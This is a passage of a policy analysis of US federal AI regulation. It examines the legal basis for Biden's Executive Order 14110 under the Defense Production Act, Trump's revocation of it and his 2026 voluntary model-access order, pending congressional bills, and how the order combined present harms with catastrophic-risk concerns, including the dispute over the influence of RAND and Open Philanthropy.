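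Mehra objects more specifically that Biden justified his demands with vague concerns about ethics, transparency and bias, which have no clear connection to defence. But the passages Mehra quotes come from the order's opening sections on purpose and principles. In section 4.2 itself, Biden asked about stolen model weights, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Mehra also accepts that AI raises legitimate security concerns, and thinks Trump could lawfully make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Trump's officials have also treated advanced AI as a defence matter. In June 2026, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff.

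The third premise is the weakest. An ordinary industrial survey describes an industry at a single point in time. Biden's order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", and some concerned how dangerous a model was rather than how much the industry could supply. Mehra concludes that the information would mainly have helped officials design future regulation.

Defenders can reply that section 705 allows the president to "require such reports" and does not limit how often. Some of Biden's questions fit the act better than others. If a foreign army steals the weights of a model that the Pentagon uses, the United States loses a military advantage, so questions about weight security seem easy to defend. Tests of a model's hacking skills also show what it could do for the government's own cyber defences. But a test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen mostly measures a threat that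 industry might create, rather than industry's capacity to support the armed forces. The best defence of that question is that national defence includes homeland security, and that agencies need to know whether the models they might use are safe. A court could have accepted that argument, or struck out the biology question and kept the others.

Mehra proposes that courts look for a clear "nexus" between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it, citing *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court decision that struck down an order by Bill Clinton. The court discussed the limits of broad statutory language, but it struck down the order because it conflicted with federal labour law, so *Reich* supports the nexus test less strongly than Mehra suggests. Biden's order had no comparable conflict with another statute.

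Another possible objection is the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in vague statutory language. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. Mehra had no figure for the cost of complying with Biden's order, but thought disclosure could require specialised staff and delay products. At $200 an hour, the 5,000 hours a year that BIS expected the whole industry to spend on reports would cost $1 million, a tiny amount for companies spending billions on AI. The political significance is greater. Mehra counted 694 AI bills introduced in 45 states in 2024, which shows that legislators considered AI a major issue.

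Opponents in industry and Congress saw the order as a power grab. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, said it would significantly expand federal power over American innovation. In March 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee held a hearing entitled "White House Overreach on AI", where critics argued that Biden had used a law about production to regulate. The argument has some force because Congress had considered many AI bills without imposing such duties. However, a president does not need a new statute if an old one already gives him the power, so the dispute depends on the wording of section 705.

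### Reporting and permission

The legal case for using the Defense Production Act would have been much weaker if Biden had required developers to get permission before releasing models. Under section 4.2, a company whose tests showed that its new model could plan attacks on power stations could report this to the Commerce Department and release the model the next day. A licensing system would have required the company to wait for approval, which officials could refuse.

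Section 705 does not give the president the power to refuse permission. Title I lets a president control how a material is distributed to civilians, but only if the material is scarce and essential to national defence. A company can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so it would be hard to argue that released software is scarce.

Title I could also be used to compel AI companies to serve the government. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over the company's limits on military use of its models, and threatened to use the DPA, among other powers (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Forcing a company to provide a service is far more intrusive than asking it for information. It is also closer to what Congress intended in 1950, when it worried that firms would put civilian customers ahead of the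 army.

### Why the cloud rules needed another statute

Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 for the planned rules on cloud companies' foreign customers. The act applies when a president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then investigate, regulate or prohibit many transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and require reports about them.

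IEEPA suited the cloud rules better than the DPA did. A foreign group renting American chips is not part of the American industrial base, and Commerce wanted to be able to restrict some foreign customers as well as collect information about them. But IEEPA would have been a poor basis for the duties on American developers, because a California company training a model on its own chips may not be dealing with any foreign party.

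Congress has to renew most of the DPA every few years. IEEPA is permanent, but each emergency declared under it ends after a year unless the president renews it.

### Why no court ruled on section 4.2

No court ruled on whether the DPA allowed section 4.2, and no developer is known to have sued. The leading companies had little reason to sue, because they had already promised to share much of the same information and would have had to argue in public against telling the government about bioweapons tests. A challenge to the permanent reporting rule was more likely, but BIS had not issued a final version when Trump took office.

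The revocation left the legal question open. A future president could use section 705 in the same way, and a company could then raise the same objections that Biden's critics made.

### The revocation

In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party had promised to repeal the order. On 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110.

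Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan and OMB 60 days to revise its memoranda on federal use of AI, a deadline OMB missed by ten days.

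| Measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Reports by developers and owners of large computing clusters | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
| BIS's proposed quarterly reports | Never became a final rule |
| Biden's instruction to write rules on foreign training runs | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers, which Trump had ordered in January 2021 | Trump's 2021 order stayed in force, but Commerce still had to finish the rule |
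| OMB's minimum practices for federal AI | Stayed in force until 3 April 2025 |
| Guidance that agencies had published under the order | Stayed in place until each agency withdrew or replaced it |
| The AI RMF and its generative AI profile | Remained available as voluntary guidance |
| The Blueprint and the voluntary commitments | Trump revoked neither |

Neither of Trump's orders told officials to return or destroy the information companies had already given Commerce, and Commerce has not said publicly what it did with it. The confidentiality rules come from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, so they survived the order's revocation. An official who wilfully publishes a company's confidential answers can still go to prison for up to a year.

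When Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended the instruction to collect reports but left in place a 2012 order in which Barack Obama had delegated DPA powers to federal departments. Commerce could therefore probably have sent developers another survey without a new presidential order.

### Executive Order 14409 and voluntary access

Sixteen months later, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which developers can let officials examine their most capable models before release.

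According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the National Security Agency and other bodies were to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities by 1 August. A model that met the standard would be a "covered frontier model". Its developer could give the government up to 30 days to examine the model before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Trump also ordered a clearinghouse for information about AI-related security flaws, but provided no new money for it. The order does not require licensing or clearance.

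Officials can learn more from this than from Biden's reports because they can test the model themselves instead of relying on the company's findings. In other ways, Trump asked for much less. Participation is voluntary, and the category depends only on hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could coach someone to poison people but was mediocre at hacking. Trump's test measures a dangerous ability directly, but only once a model exists, while Biden's reports covered training runs that companies were still planning.

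The White House said that Trump, unlike Biden, was working "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, objected that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review", and asked what officials would do if they found a threat. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether major developers would take part and whether 30 days would be long enough.

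Other critics doubted that the system was voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the unpublished framework "de facto" licensing and asked which models it covered. The Congressional Research Service says that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Companies also want to keep their federal contracts, as Tucker (2026) described in August in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

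"De facto licensing" may be too strong a term, since a company that refuses access breaks no law, but it points to a weakness of informal arrangements. Under a licensing statute, a company would normally know the standard it had to meet and could challenge a denial in court. A company that gives in to private pressure from the White House has neither protection, and the public cannot tell whether officials were too strict or too lenient.

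### The bills before Congress

A statute could settle the argument over the DPA and would survive a change of president. By early December 2026, members of Congress had three main proposals for regulating advanced AI, none of which had become law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would go well beyond section 4.2 by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department, providing for evaluations, and letting the government block dangerous models.

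Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, called for a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems. His proposal followed an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

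Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing requirement: developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

A narrower bipartisan bill introduced in the Senate would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. This avoids most of the dispute over the DPA because the government can set conditions for companies that want its contracts, but it would not cover developers that do no business with the Pentagon.

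The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, introduced in 2025, addresses the Blueprint's concerns. It would require evaluations of certain AI systems before anyone uses them. Biden could not have imposed that duty on private landlords or employers through section 705, because tenant screening and hiring have so little to do with national defence.

### The DPA's own renewal

The DPA's main powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October 2025, and Congress restored them in November. Two short extensions took the act to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted in August for a stopgap spending bill, moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September and invoked the act in late October to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*).

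The House supports a longer renewal. Its financial services committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill to extend the act to September 2031. In July the House voted 216 to 212 to pass its annual defence bill, which included a renewal through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

The committee's bill would let presidents use Title I's priority powers only in a declared emergency or disaster. It would also give public health more weight in the definition of national defence, which could make it easier to justify asking developers whether their models help people make pathogens.

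Without another extension, most of the DPA will expire on 11 December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among the provisions exempt from expiry. But section 705 itself lets the president collect information while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A president might therefore still be able to survey AI developers after losing the power to make companies put government orders first, though a company unwilling to answer could argue in court that section 705 had expired too.

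## How present harms and catastrophic risks were combined

Between the spring and October of 2023, a small group of White House officials drafted a single order that both required AI developers to report to the government, under the Defense Production Act, and called for guidance on tenant screening. People have disagreed ever since about whether the officials reconciled the agendas on catastrophic risks and present harms or just put them side by side.

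### How the White House drafted the order

Arati Prabhakar, OSTP's director, demonstrated ChatGPT to Biden in the Oval Office in the spring of 2023. *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a CNN report by Diamond from that June, puts the meeting in early April, while a *Wired* interview with Prabhakar the following year, republished by Ben's Bites, puts it in March. Staff asked the chatbot about a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware. It explained the case as if to a first grader, drafted a legal brief, and wrote a song about the case in the style of Bruce Springsteen. Staff also generated a picture of Biden's dog sitting behind the president's desk. Prabhakar told *Wired* that Biden's sense of urgency changed more than anything else in that period.

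OSTP had led work on the Blueprint, but the chief of staff's office led work on the order, which gave AI far more weight inside the government. Jeff Zients had become chief of staff in February. Bruce Reed, his deputy for policy, chaired regular meetings on AI, and by June senior officials were meeting two or three times a week. One of their first jobs was to list the existing regulations that could apply to AI and find the gaps. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who had joined the White House in 2021, became Biden's special adviser on AI that month. Barack Obama also helped, according to aides interviewed for *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023).

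Reed was a generalist who had started in politics as a speechwriter for Al Gore and had run domestic policy for Bill Clinton. In the House Oversight Committee's *Interview of Bruce Reed* (2025), part of a Republican investigation into Biden's health, he said he judged any policy idea that reached him by asking whether it was good, whether it would work and whether there was money for it. Those questions assess each proposal separately, which may help explain how so many got into the order.

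Biden took part more than presidents usually do. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order* that his cabinet and his science advisory council had each discussed AI at two meetings. On 26 October he met his aides to settle the final text, and the meeting, planned for 30 minutes, lasted 70. Reed recalled that he and Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and said Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". This popular anecdote is poor evidence that fear of rogue AI drove the order, because Reed talked mostly about fake pictures of Biden and software that can copy a voice from three seconds of sound in the same interview. Those worries led Biden to prioritise labelling AI-generated content and protecting older people from callers who imitate their relatives.

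### Security, economic and civil rights interests

Officials disagreed even about whether strict rules were a good idea. In May 2023, Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Risks Divide Biden Administration Over EU's AI Rules* reported that some White House and Commerce Department officials supported the strong measures the European Union had proposed for products such as ChatGPT, while national security officials and some diplomats thought aggressive regulation would put the United States at a disadvantage.

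Someone on the National Security Council could fear an AI-aided cyberattack and still care more about staying ahead of China, so the security side did not necessarily want the toughest rules, contrary to the usual account. The reporting duties in section 4.2 suited both concerns because they gave officials information without requiring any company to slow down.

The administration also had competing economic interests. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Zients and Reed had worked to persuade companies to sign public pledges. They needed those companies' goodwill, but the administration also had to consider workers who might lose their jobs to the companies' products. Biden's order gave innovation and workers a section each.

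Labour and civil rights groups, most of them Democratic allies, pressed the White House to deal with harms AI was already causing. The ACLU was among the groups that met officials. Its racial justice director, ReNika Moore, told Boak and O'Brien that the aim was to make algorithmic tools "work for all of us and not just a few". When Biden met civil society advocates in San Francisco in June, he told them to take as long as they needed.

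Reed told *Politico Magazine*, in a profile published on 2 November 2023, that "both sides of the argument are right". That is easy to defend as a statement about the risks, since a biased benefits system and an AI-designed pathogen can both be real dangers, but it is less useful for helping officials with limited time decide which to deal with first.

### Separate chapters for separate constituencies

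On one account, the White House addressed each group's concerns separately. If so, the order should contain self-contained sections directed at the departments each group already deals with, and few provisions that serve both agendas.

Much of the order dealt with present harms and catastrophic risks separately. Biden gave the tasks on workers mainly to the Labor Department, those on discrimination to the Justice Department and the departments that handle housing and benefits, and those on large models to Commerce. Just Security's *Experts React* (2023) summarised the order as eight priorities, from national security to international cooperation, and readers could find the ones that concerned them without reading the rest. On the day of the signing, Buchanan similarly compared AI policy to a decathlon, "where we don't get to pick and choose which events we do" (Popular Science, *Here's what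 to know about President Biden's sweeping AI executive order*).

Section 4 of the order, the safety chapter, covers both catastrophic risks and harms that were already happening. It contains the reporting duties and the provisions on biological weapons, but also instructions on labelling AI-generated content and on preventing AI-made sexual images of children, or of real adults who have not consented. Section 10.1, on the government's own AI, covers both rights and safety. It contains the strongest protections in the order, although it is in the chapter on federal management rather than the one on civil rights.

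### Shared tools and a shared institution

Another explanation is that the two camps could agree on testing. Axios reported at the time that policymakers and companies were rallying around red-teaming as the "go-to practice" for finding flaws in AI. If this explanation is right, red-teaming should appear in the order's provisions on both present harms and catastrophic risks, with a definition broad enough to cover both.

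The order's definition of AI red-teaming covers both present harms and catastrophic risks, since it mentions discriminatory outputs as well as misuse. The provisions that use the term give less attention to discrimination. Developers of large models had to report red-team results, but the interim list of subjects for those tests did not include bias. Section 10.1 asked OMB for advice on red-teaming generative AI in government. Section 7, on civil rights, does not mention red-teaming and relies on guidance, investigation, training and coordination between civil rights offices.

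On a podcast in June 2024, Buchanan made the shared-tools case for the voluntary commitments, telling Haddad that companies had agreed to test for bias and discrimination as well as security threats (Haddad 2024). He was right, but the mandatory reports left bias out.

Some people concerned with present harms did not want testing. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, wanted bans on technologies such as facial recognition. In a statement quoted by *Popular Science*, he complained that the White House relied too much on auditing methods that companies and agencies could "easily" game. Testing can measure how often face-matching software misidentifies people, but it does not address the objection that police should not scan crowds at all.

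NIST's role is a similar possible explanation for the combination. Its existing framework used "risk" to cover both an unfair triage tool and a catastrophe, and Prabhakar had once been its director. If NIST is the reason the order combined present harms and catastrophic risks, the tasks addressing each should involve NIST.

NIST produced many of the order's technical documents, including the generative AI profile, the red-teaming guidance and the guidelines on privacy, but other bodies had the power to require their use. As Buchanan explained to Haddad, the Bureau of Industry and Security had the authority to demand reports, and its questions would draw on standards from the AI Safety Institute at NIST. The Justice Department, HUD and the EEOC handled discrimination cases and did not need NIST's approval or terminology to do so. NIST's role therefore explains how the work on present harms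 and the work on catastrophic risks came to share technical language, but it explains fairly little about who had to do what.

### A list that papered over a conflict

The day after the signing, *Politico* gave the least flattering account of the order, calling it a "111-page laundry list" and suggesting that the White House was trying to "paper over the growing tension between Washington's rival AI factions" (quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order*, 2023). (The order fills 36 pages in the Federal Register, but the White House's own printing was much longer.) If *Politico* is right, the order should include something for everyone, avoid ranking its aims and postpone the questions on which the factions would have to disagree.

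The order's eight principles are unranked, and Biden gave no rule for resolving conflicts between them. He also postponed at least one serious disagreement, over whether to restrict the publication of model weights. Many civil rights and competition advocates like that small firms and independent researchers can use and inspect a model whose weights are public. But nobody can withdraw the weights if the model turns out to help with weapons. In section 4.6, Biden asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and write a report within 270 days. In July 2024, the department's telecommunications agency recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights for the time being.

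The order's deadlines do imply some ranking. Before the signing, an official told reporters that the safety and security items had the earliest ones. Developers had to begin reporting within 90 days. The Justice Department also had a 90-day deadline, but only to hold a meeting of the heads of federal civil rights offices. HUD had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening, and the Labor Department had a year to issue guidance on hiring by federal contractors. These differences may reflect the difficulty of the tasks rather than their priority, since Commerce already had a survey power and a handful of companies to write to, while HUD had to explain a complicated area of law to thousands of landlords. Even so, an agency that has to choose between tasks will usually do the one due first.

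Biden also created a White House AI Council, chaired by Reed as deputy chief of staff for policy. Reed convened it in January 2024 to review the first results, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Prabhakar told *Wired* that the council's meetings were unusually lively because the work was not already done when cabinet secretaries arrived. The order had no written method for settling conflicts, so it relied on the chair to settle them, which works well while that person is in office.

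It is somewhat unclear which conflict the White House was supposedly trying to hide. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* thought the order tried to bridge the gap between people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to speed it up. *Biden's AI Policy Team*, a hostile article in the technology publication Pirate Wires, describes Biden's White House as "perpetually of two minds about the AI industry", by which it means torn between safety and American leadership. People worried about algorithms that decide benefits and people worried about pandemics could be on the same side of either divide.

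Prabhakar accepted that the order was "extremely broad, bulky, large" and said this was deliberate, because the risks would affect different people in different ways and "over different timelines", and some were already illegal. Earlier, in remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023) within a few weeks of the signing, she had presented the order as part of one comprehensive strategy that the administration had pursued "since Day One". Her later explanation is more convincing, because the Blueprint did not mention chemical or biological weapons, and Diamond found that people who advised the White House had worried, before ChatGPT, that it was paying too little attention to AI policy.

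Of the four accounts, "separate chapters" explains most of the order's text, and "laundry list" explains the gaps. "Papering over" is slightly unfair because most of the order contained no contradiction to hide. HUD could issue guidance on housing law while Commerce asked AI developers how they protected model weights from theft. The two agendas competed mainly for staff, money and senior officials' time, and Biden could not appropriate money by executive order.

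### Who received binding duties

A common summary of Executive Order 14110 is that it addresses catastrophic risks through requirements on private firms, and present harms through requirements on federal agencies and promises to enforce existing law. The order's main provisions largely match this summary.

| Provision | Main concern | Who had to act | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4.2, large models and clusters | Catastrophic risk | Developers and cluster owners | Report to the Commerce Department |
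| Section 4.4, synthetic DNA | Catastrophic risk | Researchers with federal grants | Buy from suppliers that screen their orders |
| Section 4.5, AI-generated content | Mostly present harm | Commerce and OMB | Study labelling methods and write guidance |
| Section 7, hiring and housing | Present harm | The Labor Department and HUD | Explain how existing law applies |
| Section 10.1, federal use of AI | Both | Federal agencies | Follow minimum practices or stop using the AI |

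The summary is slightly oversimplified. The rule on synthetic DNA was a condition of funding, so a laboratory without federal grants could ignore it. The administration also placed one new duty on private organisations to prevent algorithmic discrimination, though outside the order. In spring 2024, HHS finalised a rule it had proposed in 2022 under the Affordable Care Act, which required hospitals and insurers that took federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the tools they used in patient care.

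That last case suggests why the pattern exists. Reed's group began by listing existing regulations and looking for gaps. An employer who rejected women because a computer recommended it was already breaking the law in 2023, so the officials saw an enforcement problem. No law required a company to disclose that it was training a model that might help make a pathogen, so they saw a gap, and the DPA was available to fill it. Buchanan made the point about existing law to Haddad, saying that AI was "not a get-out-of-jail-free card". Prabhakar made the same argument to *Wired* about hiring and lending.

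The argument is sound if people can use the old laws, but a rejected tenant who does not know that software scored her is unlikely to sue over it. The Blueprint's principles on notice and explanation were meant to address this problem, but Biden could not impose them on private landlords. He had no civil rights equivalent of section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information before anyone has complained.

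Section 4.2 imposed a binding duty, but it required only reports, so it isn't a sign that one side won. An employer who loses a discrimination case, by contrast, may have to pay damages and change how it hires. At the start of 2023, civil rights advocates already had decades of enforceable law, while people worried about AI-aided weapons had almost none that applied to developers. The order gave each side some of what it lacked, including the second group's first duty on developers.

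### Did future risks crowd out present harms?

Some critics thought the present-harm agenda had lost more than it gained. Senior officials have little time, and these critics argued that warnings about human extinction took up a good deal of it in 2023, so people already harmed by software got less help than they otherwise would have. The argument needs separate evidence for the time spent on those warnings and for the effect on that help.

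Officials have limited time, but they can spend more of it on a given subject, and after ChatGPT's release the White House spent much more on AI of every kind. A member of the government's National AI Advisory Committee told Diamond in June 2023 that six months earlier "my responses would be very different". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on the Blueprint, said ChatGPT had served to "democratize the fear", after which Congress and the White House greatly stepped up their work on AI. If fear of powerful AI led Reed and Zients to take up the subject, it may also have led them to pay attention to hiring software.

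The claim that future risks took most of the attention has mixed support. The early deadlines support it, as does Buchanan's remark to *Popular Science* that the safety standards and the reports on large models were probably among the order's most significant actions. But Diamond's list of what officials were working on includes misinformation, cybersecurity, economic change and equity, not loss of human control, and Biden's favourite subject seems to have been voice cloning.

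The last step is the hardest to prove, because it depends on what officials would have done without ChatGPT. The best available clue is OMB's guidance on federal AI, the most important measure against present harms. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue it by September 2021. OMB missed that deadline by more than two years, and for most of that time hardly anyone in the White House was discussing human extinction. It published a draft two days after Biden signed the order. In this case, at least, work on present harms progressed more once officials were also addressing catastrophic risks.

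Civil liberties groups' reactions support the same conclusion. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) applauded Biden for an order that "prioritizes protecting rights, safety, and privacy". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was relieved by the final text. Alondra Nelson, who had led OSTP for much of the Blueprint's drafting and had since joined the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, said in a statement that the "ambitious" order offered the guidance the country needed.

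These statements have some value as evidence, but groups that have lobbied for a measure rarely greet it with a complaint. The relief is more informative than the praise because it implies that people who followed the drafting closely had feared a worse result. The worry about crowding out was therefore more than an outsiders' talking point.

Vice President Kamala Harris tried to resolve the dispute in a speech two days after the signing, the day before she appeared at a British summit on AI safety. A White House official's background note, preserved by The American Presidency Project (2023), listed "defining AI safety" as the speech's first goal. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) described an old man thrown off his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman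 threatened with fake sexual images and a father wrongly imprisoned because of facial recognition. She concluded that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

Not everyone focused on present harms wanted to work with those focused on catastrophic risks. Brian Chen's "The Siren Song of 'AI Safety'", published in *Tech Policy Press* in November 2023, criticised the "AI safety" label. One good reason to distrust the label is that a safety problem is usually a fault that engineers can find and fix, but a man who loses his health cover may object to the insurer's policy, which the software is applying perfectly. Another is that whoever defines safety can change the definition later. Under Harris's definition, the AI Safety Institute could study bias, but Trump's commerce secretary later directed it towards risks such as cyberattacks and weapons.

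Later events separated the two agendas. Trump's order of June 2026 on voluntary access to advanced models was mainly about cybersecurity (Atlantic Council, *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called it a "course correction" that rehashed proposals from Biden's order and from Congress (quoted in Privacy Daily, *June EO a 'Continuation' of White House Approach to AI, Lawyer Says*, 2026). Trump's order did not restore the civil rights chapter, which had gained no protection from sharing Biden's order with national security provisions. Crowding out is a poor explanation for the chapter's absence, because Trump's officials opposed much of it outright.

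### The dispute over RAND and Open Philanthropy

A more personal version of the argument is that people with money and a particular interest in catastrophic risk wrote that part of the order themselves. The organisations in this dispute include RAND, a research organisation founded after the Second World War to advise the US Air Force. Another is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a funder whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its many causes include "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". It has also heavily funded a third organisation in the dispute, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

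Jason Matheny was CSET's founding director, worked in Biden's White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and then became RAND's president.

In "Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role..." (December 2023), Brendan Bordelon of *Politico* reported that a senior RAND scientist and colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, drew on the article in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). Cruz wrote that Matheny had said days before the signing that RAND helped the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

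*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, a grant page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, records a $10.5 million gift to RAND in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend it, and he divided it among policy training, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China, and a research fund on technology and security. Cruz put the year's total at $16 million. In *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, which explains a later gift, Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by Matheny's past work, including his time in the White House.

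There is good evidence that RAND staff contributed to section 4 of the order, and that a funder concerned about catastrophic risk was giving RAND a lot of money. The claim that the money determined the text is an inference. The October gift probably came too late to pay for drafting, although an earlier gift in April came soon enough, and neither grant page mentions the order.

Cruz's most specific evidence is that the order contains all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. But Alstott made them only six weeks before the order, so he may have been recommending things that officials had already decided to do, possibly with his colleagues' help. Shared wording would be stronger evidence, as it was for the Future of Life Institute and NIST's concept paper, but RAND's drafts are not public.

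Other parts of the letter are unreliable. Cruz, writing less than two months before a presidential election, described section 4 as a plan to control speech and NIST's safety standards as "woke". He said it covered every company "even considering developing" an AI model, but the reporting duty applied only to potential dual-use foundation models. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic, and when Biden signed the order, Matheny was a member of the trust that helps govern the company, though he had left it by the time Cruz wrote. These ties are potential conflicts of interest. They would matter more if section 4.2 had clearly helped Anthropic, but it imposed paperwork on the largest developers and not on their smaller competitors. A company might still welcome it as a step towards licensing, which could keep competitors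 out.

Advocates focused on present harms also had connections in the White House. On the day of the signing, the Center for American Progress announced that the order included many of the principles it had been calling for since April, including the Blueprint's framework. Nelson was by then a senior fellow there, and Neera Tanden, who had run the centre for about a decade, had become Biden's domestic policy adviser in May 2023. None of this is improper, and outside groups have always influenced executive orders in roughly this way. Because both sides had such connections, these alone cannot explain why section 4 was stronger than section 7.

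In April 2026 the conservative *Washington Examiner* published more material, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Its article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while working in the White House, hired Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow experts from universities. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so the documents do not show a donor paying for a White House official.

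The newspaper's main example of his influence is the restriction on selling advanced chips to China, and it does not mention the 2023 order. It also acknowledges that ties to a think tank do not prove that donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. That is probably the fairest reading of the RAND case too. Open Philanthropy's money helped people who worried about catastrophic risk build careers in Washington, and some of them were there when the White House wanted a draft.

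Buchanan replied that he had complied with every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.
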